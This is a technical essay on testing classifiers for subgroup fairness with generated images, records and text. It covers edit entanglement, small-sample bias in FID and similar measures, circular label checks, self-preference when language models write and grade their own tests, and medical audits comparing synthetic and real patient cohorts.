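Balakrishnan and colleagues still found entanglement after adjusting the directions. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, which may explain why long-haired men did not have higher error rates. To separate such effects, the team used a regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all the human-rated attributes at once. This can remove the influence of a beard only if raters recorded the beard. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned darker-skinned men into women, which the team noticed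 only after the rating was finished.

The tester also has to decide which features should change along with the edited attribute. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits the sex of people in photographs. It changes features such as the beard and hairline to match, and aims to preserve everything that sex does not cause. No real photograph exists of the same person with a different sex, so nobody can check an edited image against one. The paper therefore filters the edited images before using them.

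Human ratings become even more important when a generated image has no true label. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) tested systems that decide whether two images show the same person. The researchers generated 10,200 images from 100 starting faces by varying race and gender, then pose, lighting, age and expression. Nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. For each pair, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. In every demographic group, raters scored more than 70% of the images "likely real" or better.

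All three systems made the fewest errors on white men and women. The ratings make this finding more credible, but the raters may have recognised a "person" by a hairstyle that barely changed between images. Liang and colleagues removed the hair and saw similar trends. They also used an automatic classifier to find the directions for race and gender, a shortcut that Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided because the classifier's own biases could affect the test. All the images come from 100 starting faces, so they contain much less independent information than 10,200 photographs of different people would.

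*GANDiff FR* (2025), a later test of face recognition, uses 10,000 generated faces and reports a correlation above 0.85 between synthetic and real results. A high correlation supports comparisons, but it is little evidence that the error rates themselves are accurate, because the synthetic rates could all be 10 points too high and still correlate perfectly with the real ones.

Everyday photographs contain more things to change, and *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of edits. One model writes a caption for a photograph, a language model changes one part of the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. In one case, turning huskies into schnauzers stopped a classifier from recognising a dog sled. But changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent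 race.

The edits lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 points. As a control, the team passed the photographs through the same process without changing the captions, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original. This rules out damage from the process itself, but not from the edits. Fifteen people rated 50 edited images an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for the success of the edit, and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% had wrong labels, a classifier with 80% accuracy would appear to lose about 4 points without making any new mistakes. Individual cases such as the dog sled can still be real failures, but much of the average drop could come from labels that the edits made wrong.

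### Restricting an edit with masks

When features in a medical image are entangled, editing one out can also remove a feature that the test needs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead. Testing for this requires X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had only 16 of these in its real test set. When the LANCE method was used to make more, removing the collapsed lung also removed the drain.

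RadEdit prevents this with two masks, which mark areas of the image. The edit mask covers what should change, here the collapsed lung, and the keep mask covers what must stay, here the drain. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and RadEdit applies both masks at every step:

$$\epsilon = m_{\text{edit}}\odot\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + (1-m_{\text{edit}})\odot\epsilon_{\text{free}}$$

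$$x_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{keep}}\odot x_{\text{original}} + (1-m_{\text{keep}})\odot x$$

A mask is 1 inside its area and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication. In the first equation, ε is the noise to remove, which follows the prompt only inside the edit mask. Removing ε gives x. The second equation then replaces the part of x inside the keep mask with the original at the same noise level. The area outside both masks can adjust slightly, which avoids visible borders.

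The team made 628 X-rays showing a drain but no collapsed lung. They also removed the signs of Covid-19 from 2,774 X-rays but kept the marks that revealed which hospitals the images came from. For each task, they tested one classifier trained on data in which the disease nearly always appeared with the misleading feature, and another whose data or training was designed to reduce reliance on that feature.

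| Test images | Accuracy of the first classifier | Accuracy of the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, real | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Covid-19, real | 99.1% | 74.4% |
| Covid-19 signs removed, hospital marks kept | 5.5% | 76.0% |

In the lung test, the second classifier lost 12 points, either because of editing faults or because it still relied slightly on drains. If editing faults affected both classifiers equally, they would explain at most 12 of the 75 points the first classifier lost. The first classifier's much larger loss is therefore strong evidence that it relies on drains.

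The 17.9% accuracy on edited images is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform on real patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, because their lungs may still show traces of illness that the edit removed. Sixteen real cases could also have revealed a failure this large. If a classifier were right on only three of them, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 7% to 43%, far below 93%. The edited images mainly help to identify the cause of the failure, because the edit removes the disease and leaves the drain in place.

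Masks work only when the entangled features occupy different parts of the image. They can separate a drain from most of a collapsed lung, but not skin tone from wrinkles on the same cheek. Someone also has to draw them accurately. Pérez-García and colleagues tried a method that predicts masks automatically, but its masks often missed parts of the collapsed lung and included the drain. The researchers add that no current method can guarantee an edit free of unwanted changes.

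### Current image editors

Recent image editors accept plain written instructions and produce far more convincing pictures than those of 2023. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions of each, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They instructed the editor to change only the face and keep the clothes, pose, background and lighting. A check found that 97.9% of the images showed both the requested race and gender.

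They then showed pairs of versions to five models that accept images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked questions such as which person appeared to earn more. They gave each model every pair in both orders and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. The models tended to choose men when asked who appeared to earn more and women when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. They often ranked Black women lowest on income.

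Both images in each pair come from the same photograph, so clothing and background can't explain these preferences. Results on one of the other tasks were similar when the team used different editors, so an editing fault is a less likely explanation. The test is therefore good evidence of a failure. But the team can't estimate how often the models would make such judgements in practice from 48 selected photographs, however many pairs it forms from them.

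Other current tests show that entanglement persists. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six popular editors instructions about hair, accessories and pose, and evaluated about a million images. They tabulated each kind of requested change against the changes that appeared. On average, the editors made 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as a new hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle. An automatic score commonly used in such evaluations missed some of these changes.

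Almost all the editors made more unrequested changes to images of dark-skinned men and of older people. This could make a fair classifier look biased. Suppose an unrequested change alters the classifier's output in 10% of cases, whoever is in the picture. If the editor makes such changes in 40% of one group's images and 20% of another's, the output will change for 4% of the first group's images and 2% of the second's. The tester would see a twofold difference that came entirely from the editor.

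An image editor can also make a person no longer look like a member of the subgroup. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that current editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of outputs. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, and 44% for those of white people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the edited portraits of Indian people and 1% of those of white people. A tester who adds glasses to portraits of Indian people therefore needs to check both that the glasses are there and that the people still look Indian.

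### Rendering from a 3D model

Rendering avoids entanglement because the tester sets each attribute directly. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a tool that places 3D models of objects in a virtual scene. The tester chooses which features to vary, such as the object's position, the background or the camera's distance, and *3DB* renders the images and runs the classifier on them.

The team used it to find out why a classifier had trouble with coffee mugs seen from above. They suspected that it relied on the coffee, so they rendered the same mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's prediction was the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. With milk in the mug, it tended to predict "pill bottle". Only the liquid changed, so the liquid must have caused the different predictions on the rendered images.

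To see whether such failures occur in reality, the team built a 3D copy of a real room and obtained 3D models of real objects. For each object, they selected five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes in the room, using a phone app to match the positions, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

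If the renderings had no predictive value, agreement would have been 50%, because half of the selected scenes were failures. So 85% is good evidence that a failure found by rendering is likely to be real, at least for this classifier, room and set of objects. The rendered failure rate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the prediction is right 85% of the time for both successes and failures, and the classifier fails on 10% of all rendered scenes. The expected failure rate on photographs is then 0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%.

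The choice of 3D models can distort the rate even more. Leclerc and colleagues rendered one 3D model of each object in a simple pose on a white background, then compared the classifier's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. The next table gives some of the results.

| Object | Accuracy on rendered images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
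| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Coffee mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |

The photographs show many different bowls in many settings, while the renderings show a single bowl from a few angles. More renderings of that bowl would give a more precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy on it, but not on other bowls. To estimate accuracy for the whole class, a tester would need many 3D models and realistic proportions of poses, backgrounds and lighting.

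People are harder to render than objects such as bowls. Nair and colleagues note that 3D face models allow stable edits, but only to pose and expression, so they can't supply a missing age group or skin tone. Liang and colleagues combined 3D modelling with image generation by using a face generator with a built-in 3D representation, which let them set the angle of the head exactly, at 15-degree intervals. They considered this precise enough that raters didn't need to check pose. Raters still checked age and expression, which the team had changed by editing the generator's numerical code for each face.

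## How can a tester tell whether generated examples are valid?

A generated example can look realistic and still show the wrong kind of person, as many of the edited portraits did. A generated slice may have to meet four requirements: realism, subgroup membership, label validity and, for estimating an error rate, representativeness. Testers usually check each requirement with a different tool, and each tool is least reliable when the subgroup is small.

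### Distances between real and generated data

Researchers usually report realism as a fidelity measure. One of these, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), works on any data for which the tester can define a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where x and x′ are real examples, y and y′ are generated ones, and E stands for the average over all pairs. If both sets follow the same distribution, a generated example resembles the real ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is zero.

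For images, the most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. FID then compares the means and covariances of the features in the two sets, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, set out:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \text{Tr}(A) + \text{Tr}(B) - 2\,\text{Tr}\!\left((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

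Here μ and A are the mean and covariance of the real features, ν and B are those of the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features vary independently, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, summed over all features.

As with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a rare group hardly affects either measure when a tester calculates it over the whole dataset. Suppose a generator is perfect except in a group that makes up a share s of both the real and the generated data. Then

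$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{all}} = s^2\,\text{MMD}^2_{\text{group}}$$

and for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the squared discrepancy for the whole dataset is a ten-thousandth of the group's own. A difference that small is easily lost in sampling noise. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend calculating such measures separately for each subgroup.

FID comes out too high when it is calculated separately for a subgroup with few images. Its terms are squares, so chance errors in the estimated means and covariances increase the distance on average. Even two sets of real images from the same source have a positive FID. The covariance is harder to estimate than the mean because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 50 images can show variation in at most 49 of the 2,048 possible directions.

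Chen and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed features, the bias of the usual estimate can grow as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. The number of images needed to keep the bias below a fixed level can therefore grow in proportion to d², which is about 4 million for Inception. They cite a constructed example in which estimates from even 50,000 images consistently rank the wrong one of two distributions as closer.

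One correction exploits the fact that the main part of the bias is proportional to 1/n. The tester calculates FID on separate samples of one third and two thirds of the N images, and combines the results:

$$\text{FID}_\infty = 2\,\text{FID}_{2N/3} - \text{FID}_{N/3}$$

If the bias with n images is a/n, the two parts each contribute 3a/N, and these contributions cancel. But with d features, the remaining bias can grow as d³/n², which is larger than the original d²/n whenever there are fewer images than features. Chen and colleagues tested their own, better corrections on real generators, using 10,000 to 50,000 images, far more than a small subgroup has.

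A simpler precaution is to use the same number of images in a comparison as in its reference. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of tissue images, recommends this because the bias also depends on the generator, so it can change which of two generators appears better. A tester can also split the real images in half and calculate the distance between the halves, which shows how large FID is when both sets are real. For the small samples typical of medical imaging, *M3-Score* (2026) recommends the kernel inception distance (KID), an unbiased estimate of squared MMD on Inception features. The estimate can still be noisy, since twenty real images form only 190 pairs.

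The size of an FID value means little by itself. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures, advises using FID only for relative comparisons. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the values depend on the network used to extract image features. CompDiff generates chest X-rays and retinal images, and encodes age, sex and race separately from the clinical text. It had an FID of about 75 on the full chest X-ray test set, and from 109 to 237 on 16 combinations of age, sex and race withheld from training. With features from a network trained on medical images, the values for the same 16 groups ranged from 6 to 12.

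The higher values for the withheld groups could come from worse images, fewer images, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared generators only within a group, where each was measured against the same real images. The best generator stayed the same in 41 of 42 groups after they corrected FID for sample size, and in 38 when they used KID instead. They warn against using these distances to rank demographic groups against each other, because rare groups have fewer images and may also be more homogeneous.

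### People and detectors as judges

Blinded review tests realism more directly. Experts see real and generated examples in random order and try to tell them apart. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 generated ones. They recognised 45.0% of the generated images and correctly identified 92.4% of the real ones. When the generator had started from a real X-ray of a healthy person, they recognised only 34.0% and agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

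A tester needs to know both how many generated images experts recognise and how many real images they mistake for generated ones, because some reviewers call nearly everything real. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of the generated brain scans but also rejected 16.7% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study recognised 45.0% of the generated images and rejected only 7.6% of the real ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

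An average over reviewers can also hide one who can spot generated images. In *CBMNet*, a paper on classifying dental X-rays, 11 reviewers each judged whether 100 images were real or generated, and half were generated. Their accuracy averaged 54.45% and ranged from 41% to 72%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 5 points per reviewer, so the reviewer who scored 72% almost certainly saw a difference. *CBMNet* presents the average as proof that the images could be used for diagnostic training and other purposes. But a reviewer's failure to recognize an image as generated doesn't confirm that the tooth shows the stated type of decay.

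In the CompDiff study, two radiologists rated X-rays of the withheld groups for realism, from 1 to 5, and for agreement with the requested clinical findings, from −2 to +2.

| Source of images | Realism | Agreement with the requested findings |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |

CompDiff and FairDiffusion produced almost equally realistic images, but CompDiff's matched the request better. A tester who checked only realism would have missed this difference. Even the real X-rays scored only +0.75 for agreement with the report, partly because a single image can't confirm every statement in a report, such as whether a condition has changed since an earlier scan.

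Experts may also miss differences that affect a classifier, so some researchers train another model to detect generated images. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, set such a detector to reject about 5% of the genuine chest X-rays in one public collection. It rejected 4,677 of 5,000 images from a generator not used in its training, and 110 of 2,297 further genuine images from the same collection (4.8%). But it also rejected 568 of 957 genuine images from another collection (59.4%). Ordinary JPEG compression made it much worse at separating genuine from generated images.

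The detector had evidently learned features of the collection and its processing as well as signs of generation. If most members of a subgroup attend a different hospital, such a detector could reject genuine images of them. Even when it correctly identifies a generated image, the tester doesn't know whether the feature it detected would change the output of the classifier under test.

### Does the example belong to the subgroup?

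For images, testers often use an attribute classifier, a model that predicts attributes such as age or sex from the picture, and count how often it agrees with the request. If a share π of the generated images truly belongs to the subgroup, the share that the attribute classifier confirms is

$$m = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

where r is its recall, the share of true members that it recognises, and f is the share of other people whom it wrongly assigns to the subgroup.

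A classifier's recall can vary greatly between attributes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, used the attribute classifier FairFace, whose recall was 97% to 100% for gender but 70% to 80% for White faces. If every face in a slice showed a White person, as requested, FairFace would still wrongly flag 20% to 30% of the images as invalid.

A tester who knows r and f can solve the formula for π. With m = 70%, r = 75% and f = 5%, about 93% of the images belong to the subgroup. But the tester has to measure r on real members. Attribute classifiers often learn from the same unbalanced data as other models, so recall may be lowest for the rarest groups, where it is also hardest to measure. A recall of 75% measured on 20 real members has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A true recall of 85% would make π 81%, while 65% would give an impossible 108%.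 The correction also assumes that recall is the same on generated images as on real ones.

Without such a correction, the tester can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the generator or the attribute classifier. For example, when Ibrahim and colleagues generated chest CT images for five age groups, an age classifier placed only 33% to 37% of them in the requested group.

Validity is hardest to check for attributes without a sharp boundary. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the measured share of an attribute depended on which classifier was used, particularly when the attribute lies on a spectrum. Age is also on a spectrum, and for CompDiff's chest X-rays, the typical gap between requested and predicted age was 8.7 years. If these gaps followed a normal distribution and came entirely from the generator, 28% of the patients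 requested at age 85 would look younger than 80.

An attribute classifier can also predict correctly from irrelevant features. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that a model predicting race from X-rays may rely on differences between hospitals, their equipment or their treatment patterns. A generator that reproduced those differences would score well with that classifier without depicting the subgroup any better. The risk increases when developers use the same classifier's scores to choose the generator, as with CompDiff, where only versions that met minimum scores for sex, race and age were eligible. A tester should therefore check subgroup membership with an attribute classifier that was not used to select the generator.

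### Circular checks on the label

People can relabel a sample of the generated examples, but this is often impossible for table rows, since nobody can tell from a record whether an invented patient would return to hospital. A common automatic check finds the real example closest to each generated one and compares their labels. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) shows that this check can be circular.

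Hassanat and colleagues studied methods that produce extra examples of a rare class for training. The best known, SMOTE, creates each new point on the line between two real members of that class. The point's closest real neighbour is then very often one of those two members, which both have the rare label. A check that compares the point's label with its closest neighbour's label will therefore pass it, even if a real case at that position would have a different label. Hassanat and colleagues prove that more data does not remove this bias.

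Their remedy is to keep the examples used for generating apart from those used for checking:

1. Split each class at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Generate new points from half A only.
3. Find each new point's closest neighbour in half B, and count the point as invalid if that neighbour belongs to the common class.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

Researchers tested both checks on datasets with many real members of the rare class. They hid most of those members, ran the generation methods on the rest, and scored the generated points against the hidden examples as an approximation of the truth. They did this for 1,040 combinations of dataset, method and class ratio.

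| Dataset | Average error of the usual check | Average error of the split-half check | Combinations in which the usual check understated invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 31.8 points | 5.2 points | 96% |
| Telescope signals | 35.7 points | 3.9 points | 99% |
| Diabetes | 59.2 points | 3.6 points | 97% |
| Card fraud | 13.3 points | 3.7 points | 96% |

On the diabetes data, 30 of 91 methods passed the usual check, compared with 14 on data from chest surgery and 19 on data from a heart study. None passed the split-half check. SMOTEFUNA, one of the methods, came from the same research group and includes the usual check as a step. It keeps a new point only if the closest real example belongs to the rare class, so it always gets a perfect score on that check. By the split-half check, 31% of its points were invalid on the diabetes data and 49% on the heart data.

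Hassanat and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no calculation on a dataset can determine the right labels in a region where it has no examples. Suppose 1% of women over 80 have a particular combination of illnesses. A sample of 20 women over 80 has an 82% chance of including none with that combination. In that case, if a generator invents such patients, the tester can't use the sample to check whether their labels are right.

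The study's definition of "invalid" concerns training data and needs care when used for testing. Under this definition, a point is invalid if it falls where the common class is more likely, even if a real member of the rare class could be there. When Hassanat and colleagues ran the split-half check on unaltered real examples of the rare class, 18% to 84% of them were classed as invalid, depending on the dataset. These are cases such as a patient who returned to hospital although her record looked like those of patients who did not. A fair test has to include such cases because a classifier is most likely to get them wrong, and discarding every "invalid" example would leave an easy test.

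The split-half check is still useful if the tester expects generated examples to score about the same as real examples of the same class put through the same check, rather than zero. But half B must be fairly large. When it held only 35 rare examples, the measured invalidity was too high by 28 points on the diabetes data and by 53 points on the spam data. The bias fell to 2 points or less once half B held a few hundred. A subgroup with 20 members would have about 10 in each half, and fewer with the rarer label.

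### Is the mix right?

Representativeness is a property of the whole slice, so a tester can't check it one example at a time. The simplest check is to compare how often each attribute appears in the generated data and in the real data. These shares can match even when the attributes occur in the wrong combinations. Suppose 30% of women over 80 live alone and 30% have had recent surgery, and these are mostly the same women. A generator can match both shares but produce hardly any women who live alone and have had recent surgery.

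Other measures compare the whole set of generated examples with the real set. Precision is the share of generated examples that fall close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real examples that have a generated one close by. The CompDiff study defined "close" by the distance from a real image to its tenth-nearest real neighbour. CompDiff had the highest coverage of the three generators, but it was only 0.139, so about 86% of the real X-rays had no generated image nearby. Recall for distributions, a related measure, is based on neighbourhoods around the generated images instead, so a few scattered outliers can raise it. RoentGen-v2 had the highest recall, at 0.480, but the lowest coverage, at 0.084.

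These measures are unreliable for small subgroups. If a subgroup has 20 real members, the ten nearest neighbours of each make up about half of the group, so almost any generated example would count as close to a real one. Attribute shares are also uncertain. If two of the 20 women have a complicated record, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from 3% to 30%. With the accuracies assumed at the start, 85% on ordinary records and 35% on complicated ones, the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup could be from 70% to 84%. The tester needs an outside source for the share of complicated records, such as hospital statistics.

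The checks for the other requirements can distort the mix of examples, because testers often discard whatever fails. Unusual examples fail most often, and some groups lose more examples than others, as with GPT-HateCheck's entailment filter. A tester who records what each filter removes can at least see how the mix has changed.

### When related models write, label and take the test

If one language model writes the test messages, labels them and then classifies them, it may write the kind of text it handles well. It may also mislabel a message and then make the same mistake when classifying it, so the test counts a wrong answer as correct. The same problems can arise when closely related models share these tasks.

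*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with seven language models that each wrote tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers calculated each model's relative score by dividing its score by the average for all seven, then compared its relative scores on its own test and on an established test written by people. The models' relative scores were higher on their own tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge. If the average score were 60%, a difference of 0.103 would be about 6 percentage points.

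They then separated three causes. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, they had each model label human-written questions, then scored that model against its own labels.

| Cause | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating its own labelling mistakes | 67% | 80% |
| Choosing subjects it is good at | 18% | 11% |
| Writing in a familiar style | 15% | 9% |

The figures for choice of subject are less certain, because another language model, o3-mini, was used instead of human annotators. Still, wrong labels had by far the largest effect, so better prompts for more varied text would not fix most of the problem.

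In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in translation, mostly from languages with little training data. They had three leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write texts, translate them and score the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. The models placed 0.09 to 0.24 rank positions higher on their own texts than on the others' when an independent program scored the translations, and 0.26 to 0.55 positions higher when each model also did the scoring. Although the prompts asked for varied topics and styles, each model's texts resembled one another and had a narrower vocabulary than texts by people.

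These experiments concern general ability, not subgroups. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on a narrow set of patterns where it has learned little, as with rare languages, and the same may happen when it writes about a rarely mentioned group.

Using different models to write, label and take the test can help, but the models may still share mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had models reword each other's questions and revise their labels after seeing the other models' answers, and they gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest. The correlation between scores on the generated tests and scores on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. However, the four models tested on HateCheck failed on the same sentences far more often than they would have by chance, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

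Filtering examples with a second model can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy if the two models share mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of the 100 examples in a slice, all of them correctly labelled, and the second model discards examples whose labels it disagrees with. It discards 4 of the 80 examples that the classifier gets right and 10 of the 20 that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is right on 76 of the remaining 86, so its accuracy appears to be 88%, even though every discarded example was correctly labelled.

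### What wrong labels do to a score

If 5% of the labels in a generated slice are wrong, a perfect binary classifier scores 95%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. More generally, if w is the share of wrong labels, the measured and true accuracies are

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-w)a + wc$$

$$A_{\text{true}} = (1-w)a + w(1-c)$$

where a is the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and c is the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces. The formula given earlier for the hate speech tests is the case in which the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, so that c = 1 − a. With a shared source, c can be much higher. The next table shows three classifiers that get every correctly labelled example right, when 5% of the labels are wrong.

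| Wrong labels that the classifier reproduces | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Half | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| All | 95% | 100% |

The test ranks the three in exactly the wrong order.

If the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, a tester can correct the measured accuracy by having people check a sample of the labels. But if they find 5 errors in 100 labels, the 95% Wilson interval for the true label error rate runs from 2% to 11%. If the measured accuracy is 90%, the true accuracy could then be anywhere from 92% to 100%.

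Wrong labels can distort other metrics far more than accuracy. Suppose a slice has 1,000 generated patients, of whom 100 would really return to hospital, and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 95 of the returning patients have the correct label, but 45 of the other 900 are also labeled as returning. A perfect classifier would seem to miss those 45 out of 140 patients labeled as returning, a false negative rate of 32%. It would fail the readmission test described at the start, which allows at most 20%. With 500 patients in each class, the same share of wrong labels would give a false negative rate of 5%.

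## What happened when medical audits on generated patients were compared with large real samples?

Testing whether a generated slice measures a classifier accurately requires a comparison with a large reference sample, because checks on the generated examples alone can't show this. Three medical studies have made that comparison, using chest CT scans, chest X-rays and intensive-care records. In all three, generated patients gave closer estimates than a small real sample for many subgroups. In two of them, however, the generator had trained on patients who were also in the reference sample, so a tester with less data should expect worse results.

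### How the audits worked

The researchers train a classifier on real data and then leave it unchanged. For each subgroup g, they score it on a large reference sample R, a small real sample S like one a tester might have, and a generated cohort G. If m is the score, they compare two errors:

$$e_{\text{real}}(g) = |m(S_g) - m(R_g)|, \qquad e_{\text{gen}}(g) = |m(G_g) - m(R_g)|$$

If the second error is smaller, the generated cohort was the better substitute for a large real sample.

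Ibrahim and colleagues published the intensive-care study in October 2025 and the CT study in July 2026. *CompDiff* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) audited a chest X-ray classifier. Mahmoud Ibrahim, Bart Elen, Chang Sun, Gökhan Ertaylan and Michel Dumontier, of Maastricht University and the Belgian research organisation VITO, co-wrote all three studies, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

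| | Chest CT | Chest X-rays | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Covid-19 or normal | 14 findings | Death, or a stay of over three days |
| Generator's training data | 62,829 images | 31,694 images | 45% of the patients |
| Reference sample | 71,037 images | 28,174 images | 80% of the generator's training patients |
| Small real sample | 16,761 images | 6 to 47 images in each of the nine rarest groups | The other 20% of those patients |
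| Subgroups | 10, by sex and age | 27, by age, sex and race | 32, by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Main score | MCC | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the X-rays, the researchers averaged it over the 14 findings.

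The CT study used the version of Stable Diffusion described earlier. The X-ray study compared CompDiff with RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, two generators whose text prompts include age, sex and race. The intensive-care study used two public databases, MIMIC-III (38,129 patients) and eICU (113,380 patients). Each record covers the first 24 hours of a stay, with hourly values for heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, and a marker for each missing value.

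Ibrahim and colleagues generated these records with a model they call Enhanced TimeAutoDiff, which contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. A diffusion model learns to produce new codes for a requested age group, sex, ethnicity and outcome, and the autoencoder turns the codes into records. The enhanced version adds two penalties during training, one for differences between the distributions of real and generated codes, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, and one for large changes in the output when the input changes only slightly.

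### Small subgroups and large ones

For the CT scans, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the subgroups by the number of images in the small real sample. The MCC errors are in the earlier discussion of break-even size, and the F1 errors follow the same pattern.

| Images in the small real sample | Measure | Error of the generated cohort | Error of the small real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | MCC | 0.081 | 0.183 |
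| Fewer than 1,500 | F1 | 0.057 | 0.107 |
| 1,500 or more | MCC | 0.178 | 0.070 |
| 1,500 or more | F1 | 0.170 | 0.062 |

The real sample's error fell in the larger subgroups, as sampling error should. But the generated cohort's error more than doubled on MCC and tripled on F1, although the generator probably had more patients to learn from in those groups. The break-even calculation doesn't predict this because it assumes a fixed bias. One possible cause is the decision threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the default threshold worked badly for the generator's weakest subgroup, and one such subgroup could raise the average for its whole size class, since there were at most ten subgroups and each average covers only a few. The data show a crossover, but they can't establish that it lies near 1,500 images.

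The generated cohort's largest reported advantage was for girls and women under 20, where its F1 error was 0.002 and the real sample's was 0.114. The real sample had fewer than 200 images of this group. At about 90 images per patient, those images came from roughly two people, so the result mostly shows that two patients are too few for a reliable F1 estimate.

MCC may also have put the small samples at a disadvantage, because it depends on the mix of diagnoses. Suppose a classifier misses five cases of Covid-19 among 1,000 images and makes no other mistakes. If half of the images show Covid-19, its MCC is 0.99. If 990 of them do, its MCC is 0.81, even though its accuracy is 99.5% both times. A sample of a few patients can easily have a different mix from the reference sample. The researchers matched the generated cohort to the reference sample's size and demographic mix. If they also matched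 the diagnoses, the generated cohort relied on information that a tester would have to find elsewhere.

There was a similar reversal in the X-ray audit. In the nine rarest groups, the average AUROC error was 0.023 for CompDiff, 0.030 for FairDiffusion, 0.037 for RoentGen-v2 and 0.074 for the small real sample. In the nine most common groups, the real sample's error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for CompDiff. In the nine groups between them, FairDiffusion had the lowest error, 0.016, compared with 0.028 for CompDiff.

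CompDiff's error also rose with group size, from 0.023 to 0.028 to 0.038. Noise in the reference sample should be smallest in the largest groups, so it can't explain this increase. The increase may be because larger groups are more varied, so a generator that leaves out unusual patients misses more of that variety.

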